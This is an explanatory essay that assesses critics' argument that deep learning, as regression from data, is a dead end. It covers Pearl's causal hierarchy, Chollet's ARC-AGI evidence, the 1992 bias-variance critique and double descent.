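# Scaling-limits arguments against deep learning: is regression from data a dead end?

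## The argument, and what it means to call deep learning regression

Deep learning is a family of machine-learning methods in which a program called an artificial neural network adjusts many internal numbers until its outputs match a set of examples. Frank Rosenblatt of Cornell designed the first such network in 1958. IEEE Spectrum's *Deep Learning's Diminishing Returns* describes how the technique rose from obscurity in the early 2000s to dominance, with uses including translation, medical imaging and predicting how proteins fold. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, are neural networks that learn from text.

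Developers have improved these models largely by making them bigger and training them on more text. Some researchers infer from this that enlarging models, data and computing power is enough, or nearly enough, to build a machine with general intelligence, one that can handle roughly the range of intellectual tasks a person can. This is called the scaling hypothesis. Some critics reject it, arguing that deep learning is a form of regression, the statistical practice of fitting a function to data, and therefore has the same limits.

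### The argument in five premises

Stated in full, the critics' case has five premises and a conclusion.

1. Deep learning is regression. It estimates, from example pairs, the average or the distribution of an output given an input.
2. In wide domains, where inputs and tasks vary a great deal, the variance of regression dominates. (Variance is the error that comes from the fitted function changing with the particular examples drawn.) The data needed to bring it down become unobtainable.
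3. Outside its data, regression does not generalise. It can interpolate between the examples it has, but it cannot extrapolate to inputs that they do not cover.
4. Scaling laws, the fitted power laws that relate a model's error to its size, its data or its computing budget, make each further gain dearer than the last.
5. The human brain does better on far less energy and far less data.

Therefore deep learning is a dead end.

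Few critics assert all five together, but Peter Voss comes close in *All you need for Intelligence is... What?*. Voss, who favours systems built on an explicit theory of cognition, calls generative AI a "brute-force statistical process". He dismisses developers' additions to language models, including training on human feedback, document retrieval and written-out reasoning, as reactive fixes that each add limited function at uneconomical cost. He writes that a child learns language and reasoning from a few million words rather than trillions, and on about 20 watts rather than 20 gigawatts. He concludes that the field is on a "dead-end path". He touches on premise 2 only when he remarks that the developers ran out of data. Voss gives no source for the gigawatt figure and does not make clear whether it refers to training one model or running an industry.

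Other writers develop the parts of the argument that Voss treats only briefly. The psychologist Gary Marcus, in *Breaking news*, bases his case on premise 3 and calls for methods that generalise better beyond their training data. A reader's comment under his post supports premise 4 by quoting a study which found that models handling both images and text need exponentially more data for linear improvements. An article in the computing magazine ACM Queue combines premises 4 and 5. It puts the training cost of a large model at tens of millions of dollars, calls the growth in cost and energy use unlikely to be sustainable, and contrasts it with the brain's "paltry" consumption. Premise 2 has the fewest advocates in this popular literature, and at least one writer reverses it. Gwern, in *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting*, proposes that language models minimise variance, while human brains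 minimise bias, the error that remains on average because a method favours the wrong kind of function.

### Three readings of "dead end"

The conclusion can mean three different things, and critics tend to switch between them. Voss makes all three claims in one short essay: deep learning has core limitations that no adjustment can address, its costs make no economic sense, and rival designs will reach the same goal sooner.

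The first claim is that deep learning cannot work in principle, whatever the budget. This needs premise 1, a strong form of premise 3, and a linking assumption, which critics rarely state, that a system trained by regression can do only what regression does. Premise 2 could replace premise 3 if the necessary data did not exist. Premises 4 and 5 don't support the claim, because an expensive method can still work. Premise 4 is even hard to reconcile with it, because if error keeps falling along a power law, the method works, though slowly.

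A more modest claim is that deep learning can work but not affordably. This rests mainly on premise 4, and partly on premise 2, which covers the cost of data. It doesn't need premise 1, because any method with the same cost curve would have the same problem, whatever it was called. The claim also depends on how low the error must be for a system to be good enough and how fast the price of computation falls in the meantime, and the premises give neither number. An IEEE Spectrum article made a similar argument. It extrapolated past gains in image recognition to an error of 5 percent by 2025, and estimated that training such a system would emit as much carbon dioxide as New York City does in a month.

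Finally, "dead end" can mean that deep learning works but something better will replace it. This reading relies on premise 5, because the brain would prove that a more economical learner can exist. The critic must also forecast that people will find that learner and build it in time. The blog post *[Prediction] We are in an Algorithmic Overhang* makes such a forecast. It claims that the brain runs a radically different core algorithm, which makes much better use of growing amounts of data and could be described in full in a handful of scientific papers. The post also claims that present networks will never beat human brains in every domain, however far developers scale them, which is the in-principle reading again. Its sequel, *[Prediction] We are in an Algorithmic Overhang, Part 2*, concedes that the belief in a short algorithm is "just gut instinct". Deep learning could also reach human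 level before it is replaced, so a reader who accepts the forecast learns little from it about how far the present method will go.

### What a network fits, and how

The simplest form of regression fits a straight line to points, each of which is a pair of numbers. Cold Takes' *Supplement to “Why AI alignment could be hard”* gives the example of temperature and ice-cream sales. The line has two parameters, a slope and a height, and fitting it means choosing the values that bring it closest to the points. The pairs are the training set, and the loss measures how far the line misses, averaged over the pairs.

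A neural network replaces the line with a much more flexible function. The wry essay *A Surprising Development in the Study of Multi-layer Parameterized Graphical Function Approximators* describes it as a curve-fitting technique. The input passes through a series of layers; each layer multiplies the numbers it receives by adjustable factors, adds adjustable terms, and applies a simple nonlinear function to the result. These factors and terms are the network's parameters, and a large language model has billions or more. Training starts with random parameter values. The training program computes the loss on a batch of examples, works out whether slightly increasing each parameter would raise or lower the loss, and changes each one slightly in the direction that lowers it. Repeating this many times is called gradient descent. Compute is the total amount of arithmetic that training requires,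 and it grows with the number of parameters and the number of examples.

For language models, the examples come from ordinary text. Software splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Each token serves as the output of one example, with the tokens before it as the input. Pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, lowers the loss on an enormous number of these examples.

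The choice of loss determines what the fitted function estimates. Suppose the output Y is a number and the loss is squared error. Fix an input x, write m for the average of Y among all cases with that input, and let the model predict c. Since Y − c = (Y − m) + (m − c), and the cross term averages to zero,

average of (Y − c)² = average of (Y − m)² + (m − c)².

The first term is the scatter of the data around their average, and the model does not affect it. The second term is zero when c = m. The best prediction under squared error is therefore the conditional mean, the average output given the input.

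Language models use a different loss, cross-entropy. The model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and its loss at each position is the negative logarithm of the probability that it gave to the token that actually came. If p(y) is the true frequency of token y after a given context and q(y) is the model's probability, the average loss is

−Σ p(y) log q(y) = −Σ p(y) log p(y) + Σ p(y) log [p(y)/q(y)].

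The first term again does not depend on the model. The second, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is never negative and is zero only when q equals p. So the minimum is at the conditional distribution, which gives each possible next token its correct probability.

Suppose, for example, that the word "local" occurs ten times in a training set, seven times before "bank" and three times before "shop". A model that gives "bank" the probability q and "shop" the probability 1 − q has an average loss of −0.7 ln q − 0.3 ln(1 − q). The loss is 0.693 at q = 0.5 and 0.765 at q = 0.9, and it reaches its minimum of 0.611 at q = 0.7. Complete confidence in "bank" would make the loss infinite, because "shop" sometimes follows. With squared error, and with "bank" coded as 1 and "shop" as 0, the best single prediction is also 0.7, with an error of 0.21 against 0.25 for a prediction of 0.5 and 0.30 for a prediction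 of 1. No model that sees only the word "local" can get an average log loss below 0.611 on this data, because that word does not determine the next one.

A program could predict the next word from one word of context by counting which words followed it in the training set, but counting soon fails as the context gets longer. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10⁴⁷ different sequences of ten, so nearly every long passage given to a model is absent from its training set, and a table of past frequencies has no entry for it. The network has to compute a distribution for the new passage from parameters that it shares across all passages, and the dispute is about how well it does this.

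Premise 1 is thus correct as a description of pretraining, and supporters of deep learning do not deny it. In *Deep Learning Is Better Than Linear Regression*, an essay written to persuade sceptics, Jacob Buckman calls the method "non-linear regression" and regards its arrival as a paradigm shift.

### "Just curve fitting"

The best-known use of this description as a criticism comes from Judea Pearl, a computer scientist at the University of California, Los Angeles, who won the Turing Award for work on probabilistic reasoning. He told Quanta Magazine in *To Build Truly Intelligent Machines, Teach Them Cause and Effect* (2018) that "all the impressive achievements of deep learning amount to just curve fitting." In the same interview he said he was "very impressed", because nobody had expected pure curve fitting to solve so many problems. His doubt was about the next step, such as a robot scientist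 that plans an experiment and uses it to find new answers.

Pearl (2018) makes the criticism more exact in *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution* by sorting questions into three levels. Association questions are about what one observation tells us about something else, such as whether a customer who buys toothpaste is more likely to buy floss. They have the form P(y | x), the probability of y given x, and can be answered with a conditional expectation, which is what regression estimates. Intervention questions, written P(y | do(x)), are about what happens if someone acts, for example by doubling a price. Counterfactual questions are about what would have happened had someone acted differently. Answering a question at one level requires information from that level or a higher one, so no amount of purely observational data can answer a question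 about intervention.

The barometer, which Pearl mentions to Quanta in another context, shows why. We can accurately estimate the probability of a storm given a low reading from a long record of readings and weather. But we can't tell from that record what would happen if someone pushed the needle down by hand, because a world in which barometers caused storms could produce the same record. For this reason Pearl places deep learning "side by side with textbook curve-fitting exercises", and he adds that the choice of objective function makes no difference as long as the system optimises some property of the observed data alone.

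François Chollet, the creator of the ARC-AGI puzzle tests, uses the same phrase for a different complaint. His textbook *Deep Learning with Python* calls deep-learning models "big, parametric curves fitted to large datasets". In his account, such a curve is a static database whose parameters are frozen after training, so it can only retrieve stored patterns and interpolate between them. Chollet recalls that for some months after its release, ChatGPT told users who asked that ten kilos of steel weighed the same as one kilo of feathers, apparently because the web is full of the trick question with equal weights. He also argues that networks are poorly suited to step-by-step logic because they are chains of smooth geometric transformations. He estimates that language models add numbers correctly only about 70 percent of the time when they don't hand the sum to a separate program.

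His main evidence is ARC-AGI. Each puzzle shows three or four pairs of coloured grids, and the solver must infer the rule and apply it to a new grid. Chollet reports that language models grew by a factor of roughly 50,000 between GPT-2 in 2019 and GPT-4.5 in 2025, while their scores on the 2019 puzzles rose from 0 to around 10 percent. At the end of 2024, OpenAI's o3, a model that reasons at length before it answers, scored 76 percent at about $200 a puzzle and 88 percent at more than $20,000. Chollet credits the jump to adaptation at test time rather than to a larger fitted model. He grants that o3 surpassed the nominal human baseline, though to him the cost suggested brute force more than fluid reasoning. His evidence therefore counts against frozen models that answer at once, but it is much weaker against the systems that developers now build on top of pretraining.

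### From the training objective to the ability

The in-principle reading depends on the inference that a system trained by regression can do only what regression does. Chollet defends this inference by arguing that a fitted curve cannot carry out certain computations, while Pearl argues that the data lack the information needed to answer certain questions, however clever the procedure.

On computation, the step is weak because the objective fixes a target and leaves open how the function reaches it. In the addition example, a training set of correct sums pairs "4357 + 8936" only with 13293, so the conditional distribution puts all its weight on 13293. The same holds for every other pair of numbers, so the function with the lowest possible loss over all sums is addition itself. By the ordinary statistical criterion, a network that had learned the carrying procedure would be a better regression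 than one that guessed from nearby examples. Chollet's 70 percent, if right, describes what certain models learned in training and does not follow from the objective.

The same point applies to predicting text, well beyond arithmetic. To give the right probabilities for the last line of a proof, or for the culprit's name at the end of a detective story, a model has to do something that tracks the proof or the story. Liu's *A Scrapbook of Neural Network Lores* reproduces an argument that such abilities reduce the loss very little. A model that understands pronouns perfectly has an average error less than 0.02 bits per character lower than one that picks "he" or "she" at random. If the argument is right, the last small reductions in loss require the most intelligence.

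Critics can use the same arithmetic, though. If understanding contributes so little to the loss, training may mostly improve other things. *Minimizing Loss ≠ Maximizing Intelligence* argues that most patterns in most data are worthless and that people discard nearly everything they perceive, whereas a model that must predict all of its data is pushed to store as much of it as possible. A model trained on the record of chess games learns a good deal about chess but only a little about winning. This seems a fair worry about efficiency, but it doesn't establish impossibility, because it shows only that the objective rewards ability weakly, not that it excludes ability.

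The design of the network does restrict the computation. A network that passes its input once through a fixed number of layers performs a fixed number of steps, and a long multiplication needs more steps than a short one. Language models partly avoid this restriction by producing intermediate results as tokens, which become input for the next pass. Chollet notes that telling a model to think step by step can improve its answers considerably, and he takes this as a sign of how fragile the models are. The additional passes may explain some of the improvement just as well. Either way, they expand the set of computations the system can perform without changing the pretraining objective.

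Pearl's argument is harder to answer because it is a theorem. Recent papers repeat it without softening it. *Causality as the Statistical Conscience of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) calls it mathematically impossible for a model that has seen only P(Y | X) to compute the effect of an intervention without additional causal knowledge, and *Generalizing Causal Decision-Making* (2026) still places supervised and unsupervised learning at the level of association in Pearl's hierarchy. But the theorem applies only to models without such causal knowledge, and Pearl himself pointed out that language models do not meet this condition. In an interview with his co-author, Mackenzie (2023), in *Judea Pearl, AI, and Causality*, he said he had to reconsider his proof because he had not taken into account that the training text might itself contain causal information. He said the hierarchy's restrictions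 "do not hold anymore" because text may carry information from its two upper levels.

The theorem and the concession are compatible because of what the variables can represent. For a model trained on barometer readings, x is a reading and y is a storm, whereas for a language model, x is a passage and y is its continuation. The relation is still pure association, but the passage may ask what would have happened under different circumstances, and the most likely continuation may be the correct answer because people who understand causes wrote the training text. Pearl tested this with a puzzle from his book about a prisoner facing two riflemen, asking whether the prisoner would have lived if the first had not fired. After some prompting, ChatGPT answered that the second rifleman's shot would have killed him anyway, and Pearl gave the reply an A+.

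One guided conversation is weak evidence, especially when the puzzle comes from a published book that may have been in the training data. Pearl himself said that ChatGPT had no causal model and would need prompting from scratch on an inoculation problem with the same structure. His objection is now a claim about how far the ability generalises, which experiments can settle, and no longer a proof that the ability cannot exist. The blog post *At 87, Pearl is still able to change his mind* argues that a powerful enough learner can learn causality from data that describe it, from records of other agents' decisions and their outcomes, or from its own actions. Wu and Yu, in *Large Language Models and the Ladder of Causation*, conclude that models such as GPT-4 have refuted Pearl's critique of AI, but that his theory of causal models is still valuable. Pearl remains a critic, and in *AI and the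 New Face of Antisemitism* (Harris, 2026) he and Harris discussed, among other subjects, why language models will not lead to general intelligence.

Another difficulty with dismissing deep learning because "it only fits data" is that human thought may rest on fitting too. Felin and Holweg (2024), in *Theory Is All You Need*, contrast AI's data-based prediction with people's theory-based causal reasoning, which assumes that human thought does not rest on fitting. Hasson (2020), in *Neuron*, argues against that assumption at the level of mechanism. On this account, biological and artificial networks differ in circuits, learning rules and objectives, but both pursue an objective by repeatedly making small adjustments in response to what they encounter, which the article calls "direct fit". If that is even roughly right, fitting alone cannot separate brains from language models, and a critic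 has to say which differences in the fitted functions matter.

Two regressions on the same data can extrapolate very differently. *How we solve problems we don't fully understand* fits a polynomial to the positions of an orbiting body. With enough terms, the curve closely follows the observed stretch of the orbit but departs from it very quickly outside that stretch. A circle fitted to the same points, with the same squared error, stays accurate around the whole orbit. For any training set, many functions agree on the examples and disagree everywhere else. Which of them a network learns depends on its inductive bias (whatever makes a learning method prefer some functions over others that fit equally well) and on which examples it happened to receive.

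## Bias, variance and the 1992 case against neural networks

Statisticians can measure the error due to a method's built-in assumptions (bias) separately from the error due to which examples happen to be in the sample (variance). Geman, Bienenstock and Doursat (1992), in *Neural Networks and the Bias/Variance Dilemma*, used this separation to give premise 2 its clearest technical form. They treated feedforward networks, in which signals pass only from input to output, as a kind of nonparametric regression, which fits data without assuming a shape such as a straight line in advance. They concluded that such methods would need far too many examples to learn hard perceptual tasks, such as recognising objects in ordinary scenes.

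### Splitting the error

The average squared error at an input x is irreducible noise plus the squared distance between the prediction and the average output m. The prediction in turn depends on the training set D. Write f(D) for the prediction at x after training on D, and f̄ for the average of f(D) over all the training sets of the same size that chance might have supplied. Then

f(D) − m = (f(D) − f̄) + (f̄ − m),

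and squaring both sides gives

(f(D) − m)² = (f(D) − f̄)² + (f̄ − m)² + 2(f(D) − f̄)(f̄ − m).

Now average over training sets. The factor f̄ − m is the same for all of them, and f(D) − f̄ averages to zero by the definition of f̄, so the last term vanishes. With the noise added back,

expected squared error = noise + (f̄ − m)² + average of (f(D) − f̄)².

The middle term is the squared bias and the last is the variance.

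Suppose m is 10 and three equally likely training sets lead to predictions of 9, 11 and 13. The average prediction is 11, so the squared bias is 1. The predictions lie 2, 0 and 2 away from 11, so the variance is (4 + 0 + 4)/3, or about 2.67. The predictions' squared distances from 10 are 1, 1 and 9. Their average is about 3.67, which is the squared bias plus the variance.

Reducing either bias or variance usually increases the other. The k-nearest-neighbour method, which Geman and colleagues used as a benchmark, predicts the average output of the k training examples closest to the new input. With k = 1, it predicts the output of the nearest example, including any noise, so the variance is high. With k equal to the size of the training set, it ignores the input and always predicts the average of all the outputs, which varies little from one sample to the next. In a neural network, the number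 of hidden units, those between the input and the output, has a similar effect. A network with few hidden units can represent few functions and tends to be biased, while one with many can fit almost anything, including random variation in its sample.

Both terms can still go to zero together. If k grows slowly as examples accumulate, the method averages over more and more neighbours while those neighbours get closer to x. Statisticians call such a method consistent, and a network is consistent too if its builders enlarge it slowly enough as the training set grows. Geman and colleagues fully accepted this, writing that such machines will approach the best possible performance on any task given enough examples and computing power. Their argument is therefore about how many examples and how much computing power a task requires, and it implies impossibility only if the necessary examples cannot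 be obtained.

### What extra dimensions cost

The number of examples needed depends on what we assume about the target function. A weak and common assumption is that it is Lipschitz, which means that moving the input a distance r changes the average output by at most B times r, for some constant B. Bach (2020) works out the consequences for a simple estimator in *Learning theory from first principles*.

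Let the inputs be points in a cube with sides of length 1 in d dimensions, one for each input variable. Cut the cube into cells of side h, and in each cell predict the average output of the training examples that fall there. There are h^(−d) cells, so a cell receives about n·h^d of the n examples. Averaging that many noisy outputs leaves a variance of about σ²/(n·h^d), where σ² is the variance of the noise. Any two inputs in one cell lie within a distance proportional to h, so the squared bias is at most about B²h². Leaving constants aside, the error above the noise is

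B²h² + σ²/(n·h^d).

Smaller cells reduce the first term but raise the second, because fewer examples fall into each cell. The best compromise keeps the two terms in proportion, so h must shrink as n^(−1/(d+2)), and the error then falls as n^(−2/(d+2)).

Cutting this error tenfold takes 10^((d+2)/2) times as many examples, where d is the number of input variables. The factor is 100 for two variables and 10¹¹ for 20. For a black-and-white image of 16 by 16 pixels, which has 256 variables, it is 10¹²⁹. Richard Bellman named this effect the curse of dimensionality. It arises because halving the typical distance between neighbouring examples takes four times as many examples in two dimensions and about a million times as many in 20.

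This rate is optimal for Lipschitz functions, which *Introduction to Machine Learning* (2024) defines to mean that some estimator achieves it and none can beat it over the whole class. Popular methods can do worse. In *Revisiting local regression*, Bettinger, Portier and Saumard (2026) prove that nearest neighbours attain the rate up to logarithmic factors, but that trees that split the input space at random need not, because their cells become long and thin.

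The calculation corrects one detail of premise 2. At the best cell size, squared bias and variance fall at the same slow rate, so variance does not dominate. It dominates only if one reduces the bias faster than the number of examples allows. The critic's practical point still holds because it depends on the total error, which also falls slowly.

The Lipschitz assumption itself matters more. If the target function has s well-behaved derivatives, the optimal rate improves to n^(−2s/(2s+d)). With d = 20 and s = 10, a tenfold cut in error takes 100 times the data, as it did for a Lipschitz function of two variables. Bach also mentions that a learner can do much better when the function depends on only a few of its inputs. The formula describes what a learner can guarantee when almost nothing is known about the target. *Learning with High-Dimensional Data*, a dissertation from the University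 of Stuttgart, cautions that such rates are asymptotic. They describe how error falls as n grows without limit, and a finite training set may give a low error even when the exponent is poor.

### Sinusoids and noisy numerals

Geman and colleagues demonstrated the trade-off first on artificial data, where they knew the true function and could compute bias and variance directly. The inputs were points in a rectangle 12 units wide and 3 high, with three full periods of a sine curve across it. Points above the curve had an output of 0.9 and points below it −0.9. They trained every method on 100 independent sets, each with 50 examples of each class. In a harder version, they shifted each point randomly by up to one unit before assigning its class, which made the class uncertain near the curve.

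Without the random shift, flexible methods did best, with two or three neighbours or a network with 15 hidden units. With the shift, the best number of neighbours was eight or nine, and the best network had one hidden unit. Such a network can produce only a straight boundary, so it could not represent the sine curve, yet it beat larger networks that could. A network with five hidden units had a squared bias of only 0.05 with the shift, but a variance of about 0.13. Two such networks, trained on different samples, produced visibly different boundaries.

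The second set of experiments used handwritten numerals. Twelve people had each written every digit ten times, which gave 1,200 images of 16 by 16 black or white pixels. The digits were neat, copied from a model, so the experimenters made the task harder by flipping each pixel with a probability of 20 percent. They kept 600 images for testing and drew training sets of 200 from the rest, 20 for each digit. With nearest neighbours, changing k traded bias against variance, as expected. The trade-off was less clear with the networks, which did best when the experimenters stopped training early. A network with four hidden units reached its lowest test error after about 100 steps of gradient descent and then got worse, although its fit to the training data kept improving.

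The lowest error any of these networks reached was about 2 on the paper's scale, which corresponds to misreading roughly 40 percent of the digits. Variance dipped again in the largest networks, which had up to 24 hidden units. Geman and colleagues attributed this to incomplete training, though it resembles what researchers later called double descent.

These experiments illustrate the decomposition well, but they are a weak basis for predicting what larger systems can do. They used only two hundred training images, and random pixel flips do not resemble the variation in real handwriting, as the paper notes.

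### Loans, castings and handwriting

Geman and colleagues acknowledged two successes of nonparametric methods. In the first, General Motors wanted to scrap fewer engine-block parts in a new casting process. Its engineers had identified 80 process variables, such as temperatures and pressures, and had data on 470 casts. No single variable predicted success, but a decision-tree program, CART, found ranges of settings that reduced the scrap rate by more than 75 percent. The second was a neural network for judging loan applications from about 20 variables, such as income and credit history.

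The 470 casts could not cover a space of 80 dimensions. According to Geman and colleagues, the method worked because General Motors needed to find only one region of settings where castings usually succeeded, and the data were varied enough to locate one. For loans, they pointed to the many thousands of past records, a favourable number for 20 variables.

But at the Lipschitz rate, cutting the error tenfold with 20 variables requires 10¹¹ times as much data. No lender has records on that scale. If the loan problem is nevertheless easy, it must be because the probability of repayment varies with income and debt in a fairly simple way, or because lenders can accept a crude estimate. So the number of input variables alone does not determine whether a problem is feasible, even in the paper's own examples.

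For contrast, Geman and colleagues imagined a machine that reads every handwritten character a person could read without doubt. The characters might be drawn or etched with any tool on any material, at any size and angle, under any lighting. A perfect classifier exists, because by assumption a human reader always gets the right answer, and a consistent method would approach it as the training data grew without limit. But they argued that the training set will always be much too small in practice, and that a sufficient one "exists only in theory" for tasks of this kind.

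Faster or more parallel hardware would not change this, because what is lacking is examples, not computation. Geman and colleagues also saw no reason to expect more from hidden layers than from other flexible functions, though many researchers hoped that hidden units would discover the regularities of the world for themselves. In their view, a sum of bell-shaped curves should do about as well.

Geman and colleagues also connected variance with extrapolation. If the sine curve in the rectangle gains more and more periods while the number of examples stays fixed, whole waves soon contain no examples. The learner must then extrapolate even inside the rectangle, and it cannot work out where the boundary goes from smoothness alone. A learner designed to expect periodic functions could do so, but only because its designer had given it the right bias. They concluded that the important generalisations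 must be built in, though experience might adjust them later. They took the speed of human learning as a sign that brains also start with suitable biases.

They illustrated this with a further experiment on the clean numerals, comparing images in two ways. Hamming distance counts the pixels on which two images differ, so the same digit shifted by one pixel can count as very different. An elastic distance measures how far one image must be deformed to match the other, and a shift does not increase it. Nearest neighbours did about as well as the best network with Hamming distance, and significantly better with the elastic distance on the same training data. The learning method was the same, so the improvement came from knowledge about handwriting that the experimenters had supplied.

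### Testing the forecast

The mathematics in this argument is sound, and later work has not overturned it. But the forecast also assumed that perceptual tasks are nearly as irregular as the weak assumptions allow, that networks have no especially useful inductive biases, and that training sets would remain small compared with what the tasks require.

Character recognition had already offered some evidence that built-in knowledge helps. Munson, Duda and Hart (1968), in *Experiments with Highleyman's Data*, reported that general statistical procedures had error rates of 42 to 60 percent on hand-printed characters. Preprocessing that detected edges lowered the error to 32 percent.

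In *Handwritten Digit Recognition with a Back-Propagation Network* (1989), LeCun, Boser and colleagues described a neural network that read postal code digits. They trained it on 7,291 handwritten and 2,549 printed digits, and reported an error rate of 1 percent on digits from the US mail when the system could decline to classify about 9 percent of them. The network needed little preprocessing, but its architecture was highly constrained. It used convolution, applying the same small detector at every position in the image. A detector that learns to find a vertical stroke in one place can therefore find it everywhere, and the network has far fewer parameters to estimate. The same group wrote in *Backpropagation Applied to Handwritten Zip Code Recognition* (1989) that such constraints from the task can greatly improve generalisation.

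Geman and colleagues cited this work in support of their view, with some justification. But the constraints it built into the network were much looser than the built-in categories they called for. LeCun's group designed the network on the assumptions that position matters little and that nearby pixels belong together. The network learned from examples which strokes to detect and how they combine into digits.

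A result two years after the forecast was less favourable to it, because a simple method with many examples succeeded on a task that the worst-case rate would put out of reach. Smith, Bourgoin and colleagues (1994), in *Handwritten character classification using nearest neighbor in large databases*, reached 99 percent accuracy on handwritten digits with the 1992 paper's benchmark method. Their error rate fell by more than half with every tenfold increase in training data. If that pace held, a tenfold cut in error would take at most about 2,100 times the data, which is a lot, but far less than 10¹²⁹.

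Spigler, Geiger and Wyart (2019), in *Asymptotic learning curves of kernel methods*, measured the gap between the worst case and real images. They used kernel methods without convolution, which predict from a weighted sum over the training examples, with weights that depend on how similar the new image is to each one. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits with 784 pixels each, the error in telling odd digits from even fell as n^(−0.4), where n is the number of training examples. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs with 3,072 numbers each, the error in separating two groups of five classes fell as n^(−0.1). The Lipschitz assumption alone would guarantee exponents of only about 0.001 for MNIST and 0.0003 for CIFAR-10.

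Part of the explanation is that real images make up very little of the space of possible pixel patterns. Most random settings of 784 pixels look like static, while digits vary mainly in features such as slant, thickness and proportion. Spigler and colleagues estimated the effective dimension, the number of independent directions in which the data vary, from how quickly the distance between neighbouring images shrinks as a collection grows. They found about 15 for MNIST and 35 for CIFAR-10. However, *How isotropic kernels perform on simple invariants* (2020) notes that the measured exponents are well above what even these lower dimensions would guarantee, so the target functions must also be more regular than the Lipschitz assumption requires.

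The results on photographs nevertheless give Geman and colleagues a good deal of support. With an exponent of 0.1, a tenfold cut in error takes 10¹⁰ times the data, so a generic smoother would be a hopeless way to learn object recognition. Deep networks did better on a harder task, ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Spigler and colleagues cite exponents of 0.3 to 0.5 for the best networks there, so the same cut takes between 100 and about 2,000 times the data. The comparison is rough, because the collections and the measures of error differ, but it is evidence against the claim that hidden layers should do no better than bell-shaped curves.

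Object recognition improved sharply in the following decades. The annual ImageNet contest gave entrants about 1.2 million training photographs in 1,000 categories, and counted an answer as correct if the right label was among the program's first five guesses. In 2012 AlexNet, a convolutional network from the University of Toronto, won with an error of 15.3 percent, against 26.2 percent for the runner-up. In 2015 ResNet, a much deeper convolutional network from Microsoft, reached 3.6 percent. One trained person attempting the same task had an error of about 5 percent. The photographs varied in lighting, orientation and background, the same variations that, according to the 1992 paper, made object recognition infeasible to learn from examples.

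AlexNet's designers also relied on data augmentation, which means training on altered copies of the examples. They shifted and mirrored the photographs and changed their colours, and reported that the network overfitted badly without the shifted and mirrored copies. Augmentation is another way to build in knowledge. Adding a mirrored photograph of a dog under the label "dog" trains the network on the fact that mirroring does not change what an object is. On simple images, augmentation can even replace convolution. In 2010 Dan Cireşan and colleagues in Switzerland trained an ordinary fully connected network on MNIST digits that they had randomly stretched, rotated and bent, and it misread only 0.35 percent of the test digits.

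Geman and colleagues were largely right about inductive bias. Every one of these networks contained assumptions about images, either in its architecture or in its training data. Modern theorists say much the same. *Learning in High Dimension*, a set of Geometric Deep Learning course slides, calls supervised learning "glorified curve fitting" and explains that assuming only continuity leads to the curse of dimensionality, and that learners also need assumptions about geometry. But Geman and colleagues overestimated how much had to be built in. They expected designers to supply most of the categorisation and to fit the bias to each problem. In practice, convolution and a few kinds of altered copies of the training images were enough for networks to learn to recognise digits, dogs and a thousand other categories.

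Later work showed that data can also replace some of this structure. In 2020, researchers at Google introduced the Vision Transformer, which cuts an image into patches and has to learn most of the relations between them from examples. Trained on ImageNet alone, it was a few percentage points less accurate than convolutional networks of similar size. After pretraining on about 300 million images, it matched or beat them. This is the tradeoff between bias and variance that the 1992 paper described, but with a larger training set than its authors expected anyone to have. Hardware mattered after all, because only fast processors made such large datasets usable.

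The size of the successful networks is harder to reconcile with the 1992 account. AlexNet had about 60 million parameters, roughly 50 for each training photograph. Geman and colleagues would have expected the function learned by such a flexible network to vary greatly with the training sample, even with the altered copies of the photographs included, and to do badly on new photographs.

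## Why very large networks did not suffer the predicted variance

The same expectation was behind a common 1990s rule of thumb that a network should have fewer parameters than training examples. Several researchers noticed exceptions long before AlexNet.

### Oversized networks in the 1990s

In *What Size Neural Network Gives Optimal Generalization?*, Lawrence, Giles and Tsoi (1996) generated training data from a network with 20 inputs, 10 hidden units and random parameters, so they knew that 10 hidden units were enough to reproduce the outputs perfectly. They then trained new networks with 10 to 50 hidden units on those data. With 2,000 training examples, the networks with 40 hidden units had the lowest average error on new data. In a second test, they trained networks to recognise ten people from five photographs of each. The largest network had 18,210 parameters, or 364 for every training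 photograph, and made the fewest mistakes on new photographs.

Lawrence and colleagues thought the larger networks did better because they were easier to train. None of the networks in the first test reached a perfect fit, although one was possible, and extra parameters seemed to help gradient descent avoid getting stuck. They expected the advantage to disappear if the small networks could be trained perfectly. Their results therefore show that spare capacity can be harmless, but not that it reduces variance. With only 200 examples, networks of every size did badly.

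Four years later, Caruana, Lawrence and Giles, in *Overfitting in Neural Nets*, found part of the mechanism. They fitted 21 noisy points from a sine curve. A polynomial of degree 20 passed close to the points but swung away from the curve between them, while a network with 151 parameters stayed close to the curve throughout. They then trained networks with 2 to 800 hidden units on seven harder problems, with 100 to 1,000 examples each. Networks that were too large did worse on only three of the problems, and not by much. Making a network slightly too small usually hurt performance more.

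To find out why, they followed a network with 800 hidden units as it learned to pronounce English text. Early in training, its predictions were most like those of the best network with 10 hidden units, then like those of the best with 25, then 50, and so on. Gradient descent starts with small parameters and needs many steps to make them large, so a big network learns simple functions before complicated ones. Stopping early can therefore give much the same result as using a smaller network. The number of parameters determines which functions a network can represent, but which of them it learns also depends on the training algorithm. The same networks overfitted more when the experimenters used a faster method called conjugate gradient.

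### Double descent

In *Reconciling modern machine learning practice and the bias-variance trade-off*, Belkin, Hsu and colleagues (2018) measured what happens as a model grows from too small to fit its data to far larger than fitting requires. In one experiment they used 10,000 handwritten digits from MNIST. Their model computed fixed, randomly chosen features of each image, and training adjusted only the weight given to each feature. When several sets of weights fitted the data exactly, the researchers chose the set with the smallest sum of squares.

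When Belkin and colleagues added features, the error on new digits first fell and then rose, as classical theory predicts. At 10,000 features, the smallest number that could fit all the examples exactly, the model was useless as a classifier. With still more features, the error fell again and eventually dropped below its earlier minimum. They called this pattern double descent, and they called the size at which an exact fit first becomes possible the interpolation threshold. "Interpolation" here means passing exactly through the training examples.

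An ordinary neural network trained on 4,000 digits showed a similar pattern. Its threshold was about 40,000 parameters, the number of examples multiplied by the number of classes. Using the same calculation, Belkin and colleagues estimated that a network might need about a billion parameters to fit ImageNet exactly. AlexNet had 60 million, so it was probably below the threshold, where the classical account still applies. This makes it a weaker counterexample to that account than its 50 parameters per photograph suggest.

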